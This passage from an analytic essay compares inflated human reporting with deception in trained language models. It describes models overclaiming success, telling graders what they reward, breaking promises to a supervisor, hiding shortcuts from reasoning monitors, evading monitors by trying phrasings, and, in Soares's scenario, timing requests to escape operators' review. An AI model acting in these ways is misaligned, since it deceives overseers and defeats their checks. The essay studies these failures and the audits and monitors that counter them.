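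*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adapts a definition from research on animals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts reasonably on that belief, and in doing so benefits or could benefit the sender. The survey separates deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or senseless content but gains nothing from anyone's response. The agent that reported 14 pending items instead of ten would count as hallucinating.

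The survey's definition avoids intention but still refers to the sender's beliefs. A hoverfly presumably has no belief about whether it is a wasp, so it doesn't count as a deceiver. The sincere manager doesn't count either, because head office ends up believing exactly what the manager believes. A definition that refers only to a signal's effect and why the signal persists avoids both problems, and the phrase "intent-free deception" relies on a definition of that kind.

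| Case | Deception if it requires intent? | Deception if misleading others explains why it persists? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere branch manager | No | Yes, if promotion spread the habit |
| Hoverfly | No | Yes |
| Overclaiming model | Only if the model aims to mislead | Yes, if graders believed such claims and training reinforced them |

On the functional definition, whether the manager's report is deceptive depends on the company's past. A report of 55 is deceptive if generous counting spread because head office believed the figures and promoted the people who sent them. An identical report from a new manager elsewhere, who makes the same error on the first day, is only a mistake. This seems strange if deception is something one person does to another, but it makes more sense as a description of a practice that many people share.

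Under the functional definition, whether a language model is deceptive depends on its training, not its mind. Training is easier to investigate, but this requires training experiments, like the one by Wen and colleagues, rather than tests of finished models.

### How a few lines of code can mislead

In *Algorithms of Deception!*, Zack Davis shows how simple a misleading reporter can be. A source produces the numbers 1 to 4 at random. Half are ones, a quarter are twos, three sixteenths are threes and one sixteenth are fours. A short program called Reporter passes numbers on to another program, Audience, which estimates how common each number is. If Reporter passes on every number, Audience's estimates are accurate.

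Davis then changes Reporter so that it reports every four but only a fifth of the other numbers. Out of 1,600 numbers, it would report all 100 fours and about 300 of the remaining 1,500. Every item in the report is true, yet Audience concludes that a quarter of the numbers are fours, which is four times the true share. In another version, Reporter reports every number but puts ones and fours into a single category. Audience divides the category equally and estimates 28 per cent for each, when the true figures are 50 per cent for ones and about 6 per cent for fours. The managers' word "completed" misleads in the same way when it covers both finished and stalled jobs.

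Davis next imagines the programs as people. Audience has staked her life's work on her estimate, and Reporter happens to sell something her plans require. When the plans fail, she accuses him of lying. He replies that everything he reported was true, and Davis describes him as "perfectly sincere". Like an eight-line program, he has no intention of deceiving her.

Davis suggests that deception is communication that systematically makes the listener's predictions less accurate, when the listener reasons in a way that would work well with honest reports. This definition covers the hoverfly and the sincere manager. It also seems to cover the faulty thermometer, since it doesn't require that the signal persist because it misleads.

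### Who is responsible?

People usually blame a liar for meaning to mislead, but they also hold each other responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. A head office that has never thought about stalled jobs has made a mistake. If head office keeps the ranking after an auditor explains that it favours generous counters, head office shares responsibility for the inflation that follows, even though it doesn't want any. Carrie Tolstedt, who had warned about Wells Fargo's sales rewards in 2004, was in a similar position.

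How much a sincere manager is to blame depends on what the manager could easily have found out. A commenter on *Algorithms of Deception!* points out that Audience could have asked each Reporter whether his reports would let her work out how common fours are. A Reporter who said yes would be either lying or too incompetent to rely on. Head office could likewise ask how many of the 55 boilers have passed their final safety check. A manager who answers "55" without looking can no longer claim to have innocently misunderstood the word "completed".

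Blaming people only for what they intend also means that "sincerity is selected for", as another commenter puts it. If the company dismisses managers who knowingly overcount but forgives those who didn't know the rule, managers do better if they never read it.

A language model cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility falls on the people who train and use it. Developers are in the position of head office because they choose the graders, see the results and can change the parameters. They might reply that the model fooled them too. Wen and colleagues warn that this can happen, because developers who check a few outputs can make the same mistakes as the judges in the study. That excuse is weaker when an agent claims to have read a file and its transcript shows that it didn't, and weaker still once researchers have published how often such claims occur. Users who pass on a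 report they could have checked are also partly responsible, although most know little about how the developer trained the model.

### How training could produce something like intent

Gradient descent doesn't require a model to have aims, but it may produce one that does. Suppose a model has failed a task. Half of all graders never check such tasks, and they score a false claim of success at 0.9. The other half always check, and they score it at 0.1. All graders score an honest admission of failure at 0.5. A model that always claims success averages 0.5, and so does one that always admits failure. A model that recognises which graders will check, and claims success only to the others, averages 0.7, so training favours it over both.

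The model could still be following a set of habits, each triggered by some clue in the task. But as graders become more varied, it would need habits for more and more clues. A general rule of working out what each grader rewards and doing that then has an advantage. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect further training to make models rely on this rule more, because it scores well in many settings.

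### When must a model learn its overseer's mistakes?

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about models that learn to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. Suppose an AI assistant reads 100 job sheets for work on boilers and says whether each job is finished. Fifty jobs are finished. Five are unfinished because a part is missing, though the boiler runs, and in the other 45 the boiler doesn't run. The evaluator is a clerk who only checks whether the boiler runs, and the assistant earns a point each time its answer matches the clerk's.

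True answers earn 95 of the 100 points, because the clerk wrongly believes that five stalled jobs are finished. The assistant can earn the other five points by calling those jobs finished too. It can learn to do this because it can see that a part is missing and predict that the clerk will overlook it. If the clerk instead made five mistakes at random, true answers would still earn 95 points, but the assistant could not do better on average because it could not predict the mistakes. The clerk is wrong equally often in both cases, but the assistant gains from false answers only when the mistakes are predictable.

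In general, let x be the model's input, y the truth and e the evaluator's answer. The honest answer is the most probable value of y given x. The answer with the best expected score is the most probable value of e given x. Mistakes are learnable if these two answers differ for some x that occurs in training. For a yes-or-no question whose answer can be determined from x, this means the evaluator is wrong more than half the time in some kind of case identifiable from x. By the theorem, every sufficiently capable model will then give the evaluator's most probable answer instead of the honest one.

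Put like this, the result is close to obvious. The harder part is showing that the model knows better than the evaluator. For that, the proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which says roughly that an agent able to adapt to any change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. The new theorem needs several assumptions:

- The model always gives the answer with the best expected score, however circumstances change.
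- The score depends only on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The answer affects the score directly, without first changing anything else in the environment.
- No single strategy is best in all circumstances.
- The model and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and the model is never wrong about what it directly observes.

The proof also uses a lemma that assumes the model has enough information to determine the right answer. Even with these assumptions, the theorem covers almost all environments, but not all.

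No real model satisfies the first assumption. Agents that edit files and run programs generally break the third, because their actions change what graders later look at. The theorem therefore describes what training rewards and doesn't predict what a particular model will do. In the example, copying the clerk's mistakes earns only five extra points in 100, and training might end before the model learns to do it.

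The theorem also doesn't specify a motive. Friedl and colleagues call an answer dishonest if it differs from what the model considers most likely. By this definition, a model must have something like beliefs to be dishonest, but it doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training. If every running boiler in the training sheets belongs to a finished job, telling the truth and copying the clerk always earn the same score. Feedback on the answers alone then cannot guarantee which of the two the model learns, and the difference may appear only when the model is given a stalled job after training. Smyth and colleagues reason similarly when they suggest that overclaims may come from training tasks that are too easy.

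### Reflexes

The simplest account of why trained models mislead is that they repeat fixed habits that earned reward in training, whether or not those habits still achieve anything. Greenblatt suspects that a collection of learned habits explains overselling, which fits this account. Suppose a user tells a model that glowing summaries are useless to him, and the model agrees, correctly explains why, and then writes another one. This looks like habit, because a model trying to please him would have stopped writing them.

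If models work like this, their misleading reports are no more intentional than a hoverfly's stripes. Reflexes can also mislead only in limited ways. A model that has learned to end every report with "all tests pass" will mislead readers who don't check, but it won't invent a new explanation when someone checks and finds a failure.

### Reward-seeking

Alternatively, the model may have learned to aim at reward itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a family of motives centred on doing well in training and tests. A reward-seeking model aims for a high score on its current task, while a related kind aims to keep developers using it. According to the post, current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like the result of such motives.

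Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured whether models behave this way. By "belief" they mean information that affects what a model does. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor to be honest.

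A model that acted on reflex alone should break the promise about equally often in both copies. A model that followed the leadership should break it more often when, according to the documents, leadership valued finishing the task. A reward-seeker should break it less often in that case, because it would follow the grader instead.

The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

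Tests of coding style showed a similar trend, although its strength varied between tests. The models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed little over the training run. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorb any new document more readily.

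Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. On average, the unmodified open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

This is the strongest evidence that something like a motive can develop during training. But it comes from experimental versions without safety training, which OpenAI did not release in that form. The researchers also point out that the same model might rely on simple habits in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when a task resembles its training.

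Wanting a high score is still different from wanting to deceive. In the promise experiment, the documents described what the grader rewarded, so the model did not have to fool the grader. It broke its promise to the supervisor because it expected that to score well. But if a grader rewards finished work and cannot tell whether the work is finished, the model can get the score by making the grader falsely believe that it is. If the model has an internal representation of the grader and says the work is finished because the grader will believe it, its behaviour comes close to deception even on the traditional view.

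### Problem-solving

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares describes how deception could arise even if training never rewarded a misleading report. He imagines an AI system that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving them. Long instructions cause long delays because the operators stop to read them. The system cannot think about avoiding the operators' review, so it treats the delays as an ordinary engineering problem.

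The system translates the problem into an abstract network, a method that has worked well on other problems, and searches for a solution. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests first. In effect, the system has learned when the operators are least likely to look closely. None of the steps is deceptive by itself, and each is useful elsewhere, so the developers could not remove them through training without making the system much less capable.

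Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, and offers no experiment to support it. He uses it to show that a system good at solving problems could discover a use for deception while working, even if it had never deceived anyone before. Overclaims on routine tasks are weak evidence for this account, because a habit would produce them too. Better evidence would be a model that finds a new way to mislead its overseer after developers have blocked the ones it used in training.

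### What happens when the overseer's wishes change?

Suppose an overseer has been rewarding false claims of success by mistake. The overseer then announces that an honest admission of failure will score higher, and starts grading that way. The three accounts predict different responses.

| Account | After the announcement | After further training | When nobody grades the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Little change | Change as new habits replace old ones, perhaps slowly | Old habits continue |
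| Reward-seeking | Quick change, if the model believes the announcement | Very quick change | Hard to predict, because there is no score to aim at |
| Problem-solving | Honesty where it serves the model's goals | New ways to mislead, if misleading still helps | Deception wherever it is useful |

Redwood Research argues that reward-seekers should need little retraining, because they mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns reward. Describing the new grading to them might be enough if developers have always described rewards truthfully, but models could stop trusting these descriptions if developers lie. This flexibility is also a danger, because an outsider who can offer rewards might redirect the model too.

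A quick change towards honesty does not prove that a model is seeking reward. A model trying to do what its developers ask would change as quickly, and so would a sincere branch manager once somebody explained the rule. The two kinds of model behave differently only when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want, which is why Højmark and colleagues created that conflict.

They also used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because, in some transcripts, a model recognised such a prompt as a test. In one case, the model then sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that choice. An observer who saw only the final answer would have thought the model cared about the user.

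More than one account can also be true of the same model. Reflexes may explain the flattering summaries that annoy users in ordinary work, while the same model seeks reward on tasks that look like training. In that case, telling the model that nobody wants overclaims might reduce them in one setting and have no effect in the other.

### Can a probe detect the difference?

Another approach is to look inside the model with a probe, a small program that estimates some property of the model's output from the numbers the model computes while producing it. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from a pair of very short examples in which a model is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the model's internal numbers in the two cases defines a direction, and the probe scores other outputs by how far their numbers lie along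 it.

Researchers tested the probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3 per cent, which is how often it would rate a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by replacing the simple comparison with a small neural network and testing many settings. Their version worked well on the sleeper agent. On their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, even the best version did little better than guessing.

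This doesn't show that the ordinary model had no deceptive intention for a probe to find. Wen and colleagues call deception intended or unintended according to what the researchers intended, and nobody has established that the sleeper agent itself intended anything. Its trigger also switches it between two distinct ways of behaving, which may be easier to detect than a general tendency to write convincing but wrong programs. And the ordinary model was small, so it may have been unable to distinguish its wrong programs from its correct ones. A follow-up study could test whether the model can identify its own errors, then apply the probe only to those it identifies.

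## Which checks reduce the problem?

An organisation can reduce inflated reporting without finding out who meant to mislead. Audits narrow the gap between reported and actual results. Overseers can also give reports less weight or change what newcomers learn.

### Inspectors who don't answer to the people they inspect

In 2009, China's National Bureau of Statistics and other central authorities began punishing local leaders who falsified data, with penalties ranging from a warning to dismissal. The rules also covered leaders who failed to notice severe distortion in their county's figures, so leaders could not just blame the local statistics office. To detect false figures, the bureau used survey teams it had placed in 40 per cent of counties in 2005 to collect data on prices, incomes and harvests. The bureau appointed and paid these teams, whereas county leaders control the staff and budgets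 of the local statistics offices.

Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, compared counties with and without teams, using data on 1,779 counties from 2005 to 2018. He too used night-time light to measure exaggeration. Exaggeration followed similar trends in both groups before 2009. Afterwards, it fell by 0.58 percentage points in counties with teams relative to the others, or 5.3 per cent of average reported growth. Most of the teams had developed from rural survey teams that the bureau assigned to counties more or less at random in 1984. An estimate based on that assignment was similar, at 0.49 points (standard error 0.23).

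The improvement came from leaders responding to incentives. Nian found an improvement about as large when comparing the same leaders before and after 2009, and counties with teams did not change leaders more often. The effect was weaker in provinces with poor institutions, where leaders could more easily obstruct a team or win it over. It was also weaker among younger leaders, who had more to gain from promotion.

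Selection depends on differences between leaders, so lower average exaggeration does not by itself weaken it. Those differences may even have grown if the most ambitious leaders cut their exaggeration least. Uneven checking also creates a new difference, because a leader without a survey team can keep reporting an extra half point of growth while a rival with one cannot. Nian did not test whether unchecked leaders won more promotions as a result.

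In Nian's theoretical model, leaders exaggerate less if their superiors disqualify anyone they catch than if they only subtract the exaggeration from the growth figure. After a subtraction, a leader competes on the true figure, so without a separate punishment, getting caught leaves them no worse off than reporting honestly.

### Expecting more from reports that are probably inflated

An overseer who cannot check reports can still discount them. Chinese party secretaries rarely win a powerful vice-provincial post after the age of 56, and each year's growth figures come out the following spring, so the figure for the year they are 55 is the last one likely to help them. In data on 536 secretaries, Yi found that reported growth was 0.7 points higher at 55 than at other ages, with no matching rise in night-time light or electricity use. Secretaries promoted on their figures at 55 had reported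 1.45 points more growth than those promoted at other ages. Yi concludes that superiors expected the exaggeration and required higher figures to compensate.

This comparison covers only officials who won promotion, and exaggeration alone would raise their average even if the bar for promotion had not risen. If the bar had not risen, more secretaries should have won promotion on their figures at 55, but Yi found no significant difference between ages. However, each extra point of reported growth raised the yearly chance of promotion by only about one percentage point, so an exaggeration of 0.7 points would have changed the promotion rate too little to show up in about 1,400 yearly records. The data are therefore consistent with a higher bar but do not establish that there was one.

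A higher growth bar for one age group stops its members from overtaking younger rivals by exaggerating. It doesn't change the ranking within the group, and it penalises a 55-year-old secretary who reports accurately and so must actually achieve the extra growth.

Yi also found a check that doesn't require an inspector. Secretaries aged 55 overstated growth less when their mayor had been in office longer and so was more likely to inherit the inflated figure.

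### Funding by lottery

If grants are awarded by lottery, a flattering report cannot improve a lab's chance of winning one. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) tested this idea in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* by adding research grants to the 2016 simulation of laboratories. Each of the 100 labs starts with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and enough money for ten studies. In every round, ten labs apply for a grant and one receives it. Unlike in the 2016 simulation, careful work does not take longer.

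When grants went to the applicant with the most publications, false findings came to dominate the literature. A pure lottery slowed this but ended up no better, because new labs still copied whichever lab had published most. Giving every grant to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate worked well, especially when grants were small and labs had to keep winning them.

Less strict funding rules also worked. A lottery that excluded only labs with false-positive rates of 30 per cent or more cut the share of false findings by 60 per cent in many of the settings. Reserving about a fifth of grants for the most careful labs and drawing lots for the rest helped too. The lottery itself favours no lab, so the improvement comes from the quality test.

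Smaldino and colleagues also varied what journals publish in their model. If journals print only positive results, a lab with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent publishes 12.5 per cent of its studies, while a lab that confirms every false hypothesis publishes 98 per cent. If journals also print half of all negative results, the first lab publishes 56 per cent and the second 99 per cent. The careless lab keeps some advantage unless journals print negative results as readily as positive ones.

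Peer reviewers who caught most but not all false results made the published literature more reliable, but the labs' own methods remained poor. Labs that produced more positive results still published more, so other labs still copied them. If reviewers later became less careful, false findings would quickly return to the journals.

The proposal's main weakness is that the simulated funder knows each lab's false-positive rate. Real funders would have to estimate it. Smaldino and colleagues warn that this takes many hours of expert work and that labs could game an automatic score. If funders treated a preregistered plan as proof of care, labs could learn to write plans without becoming more careful, just as rewarding replications in the 2016 model selected for quick, careless replications.

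### Teaching a common standard

Head office could keep its ranking and change what trainees learn. In the repair company, trainees picked up half of the promoted managers' extra inflation, which raised inflation by about 2 jobs a round. If a fixed definition of "completed" cut that share to a tenth, inflation would rise by only 0.4 jobs a round. Trainees could still learn boiler repair from the best managers and would need to learn only the counting rule elsewhere.

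However, written rules change faster than habits. Smaldino and colleagues point out that people learn research methods partly from unwritten, tacit knowledge. A trainee may read the manual in the first week and then spend a year watching how a manager counts stalled jobs.

Developers of language models can keep transcripts that contain false claims out of later training data, but they need some other check to find those claims first.

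### Rewarding an honest account separately

When a model fails a task, an honest report often scores lower than a false claim of success. In the earlier example of a failed repair, an admission scored 0.5 and a false claim averaged 0.7. In late 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed scoring honesty separately from the answer. After answering, the model writes a "confession" about whether it did what it should have done. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure does not lower the answer's score.

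Suppose the judge of confessions is as easy to fool as the overseer in the example. An honest confession scores 1. A false one scores 1 if it fools the judge, which happens three times in four, and 0 otherwise. Honesty then averages 1 and lying averages 0.75, so training favours honesty even though the judge misses most lies. If the judge also rejects some honest confessions, honesty still scores higher on average as long as the judge rejects false ones more often. Head office could do something similar by asking managers to list their stalled jobs on a form that isn't used in promotion decisions.

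A confession doesn't correct the original answer or change the training that rewarded it, so it helps only if somebody reads it. If developers used confessions to lower the scores of the answers, the model would again gain by hiding its failures. Li and colleagues add that the method depends on models recognising their own defects. The purchasing agent that picked suppliers with "American" in their names might not have recognised that it had anything to confess.

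### Showing the overseer the whole record

In 2017, researchers solved their problem with the robot by adding white lines to its scene, which changed what the overseer could see. In November 2026, Li and colleagues proposed doing the same for agents by training a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of an agent's actions.

To flag suspected deception, the monitor must name the behaviour, quote evidence from the record and explain the connection. A program checks whether the quoted words occur in the record, and a third model, the verifier, judges whether they support the accusation. Training rewards the monitor and penalises the agent when an accusation is supported, and penalises the monitor when it is unfounded. The agent and the monitor both continue training, so the monitor can learn to recognise new forms of deception.

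Li and colleagues tested this on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters that had already learned to cheat. In one task, the agent answered factual questions and could break the rules by looking up the correct answers. In another, it played a professional who had made a mistake or had a hidden goal, and a user then questioned it. The table gives the results for the largest agent.

| How the agent was trained | Used the forbidden answers | Correct without them | Deceptive in role-play |
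|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 100% | 0% | 31% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 37% | 35% | 80% |
| Fixed monitor that writes critiques | 25% | 38% | 97% |
| Monitor that trains alongside the agent | 0% | 47% | 7% |

Deception first fell, then rose sharply under the fixed monitor that gave verdicts. Li and colleagues explain that the agent tried many phrasings until one got past the monitor, and training then reinforced that phrasing. Agents trained by the older methods invented respectable reasons for what they had done, or admitted a deliberate act but called it an accident. The size of this effect is uncertain because fixed monitors did not consistently increase deception in the two smaller agents, and the role-play results varied widely.

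A trained monitor with only 3 billion parameters did about as well against the largest agent. The verifier's accuracy mattered more than the monitor's size. Without the check on quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent went back to using the forbidden answers almost every time, presumably because the penalties then depended too little on what it had done.

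The question-answering task is a favourable test, because looking up a forbidden answer leaves a clear trace. A complete record of an agent's actions helps less when the important fact, such as whether a boiler is safe, is not in the record. It is unclear how well the method would work on much larger models. In the role-play, the honest agent got a lower score from the reward model (2.41) than the agent trained only for the task (3.16), so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the more deceptive agent.

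### How a partial check can backfire

A check that catches only some kinds of inflation lets the others spread. Suppose 80 per cent of the repair company's managers count jobs strictly, 15 per cent also count boilers that lack a safety check, and 5 per cent count a return visit as a second job. Either habit adds five jobs to a manager's report. Managers with five extra jobs train 1.5 times as many newcomers as strict ones, and trainees copy their trainer's habit.

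Head office starts phoning customers to ask whether their boiler has passed its safety check, and strikes out any job where it hasn't. These calls don't reveal return visits, because the customers who had them also have a safe boiler.

| | Count strictly | Count unchecked boilers | Count return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After 10 rounds without calls | 6% | 70% | 23% |
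| After 10 rounds with calls | 21% | 4% | 75% |

Counting unchecked boilers no longer helps anyone win promotion, so managers who count return visits face less competition and become the majority. At the start, the calls cut average inflation from 1 job per manager to 0.25. After ten rounds, inflation is 3.8 jobs with the calls and 4.7 without them, and after 20 rounds it is almost exactly 5 with or without them. The calls catch fewer managers over time, so head office may well conclude that reporting has become more honest.

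In this example, total inflation is never higher with the check than without it. The check can still do harm if the calls make head office trust the figures more, or if the hidden habit is the more damaging one.

Something similar happened in a training run at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts to earn reward without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

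During training, words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

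If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. Open cheating therefore declined much less than the 61 per cent drop in wording suggests. A developer who monitored only the wording would have thought the penalty was working.

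Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning and use what they find to repair a faulty task or grader. Head office could likewise audit a random sample of branches each year to estimate total inflation, without using the results to rank anyone. Managers gain nothing by evading such an audit, so it remains a better guide to whether the other checks work, although it does not reduce inflation directly.

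### What the checks cost

The table compares some of these costs for the repair company. The standard deviations are still 10 jobs for outcomes and 5 for inflation, and an audit is assumed to reveal the true outcome. Head office promotes ten of 100 managers, and leads are in jobs per month.

| How head office chooses | Audits | Lead in outcomes | Lead in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten best reports | 0 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
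| Ten at random from the best 50 reports | 0 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Ten at random from all 100 managers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit the best 20 reports, then promote the best ten outcomes | 20 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Audit everyone, then promote the best ten outcomes | 100 | 17.5 | 0 |

Drawing lots among the best 50 more than halves the lead in inflation, but it reduces the lead in outcomes by just as large a share. A lottery is therefore most attractive where reports contain little information about good work, or where a few extreme exaggerators would otherwise take the top places. Where reports are fairly informative and audits are possible, auditing a shortlist is much better. It achieves nearly as much as a full audit with a fifth of the inspections.

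Audits still cost money. China could use survey teams it already paid to do other work, but other governments may have to create such teams. Developers have an advantage because the software that runs an agent keeps a record anyway, though having a monitor read long records makes training more expensive.

Weaker rewards for results may also reduce effort. Suppose developers try to discourage false claims by raising the score for admitting failure from 0.5 to 0.75, while a real solution still scores 0.9. Admitting failure would then score higher than a false claim, but solving the task would earn only 0.15 more than admitting failure, instead of 0.4. Under the simple training rule used earlier, the odds of solving the task rather than admitting failure would grow by 16 per cent a step instead of 49 per cent. If the overseer instead caught three false claims in four, false claims would average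 0.3, less than the original 0.5 for admitting failure, and a real solution would still earn 0.4 more than an admission.

In the Chinese counties, better checking may even have made leaders work harder to attract business, because they could no longer exaggerate so freely. Nian found that, after the reform, loans to small firms rose by roughly a quarter in counties with survey teams compared with other counties, and about 5 per cent more firms registered. But growth in night-time light hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the local economy gained.
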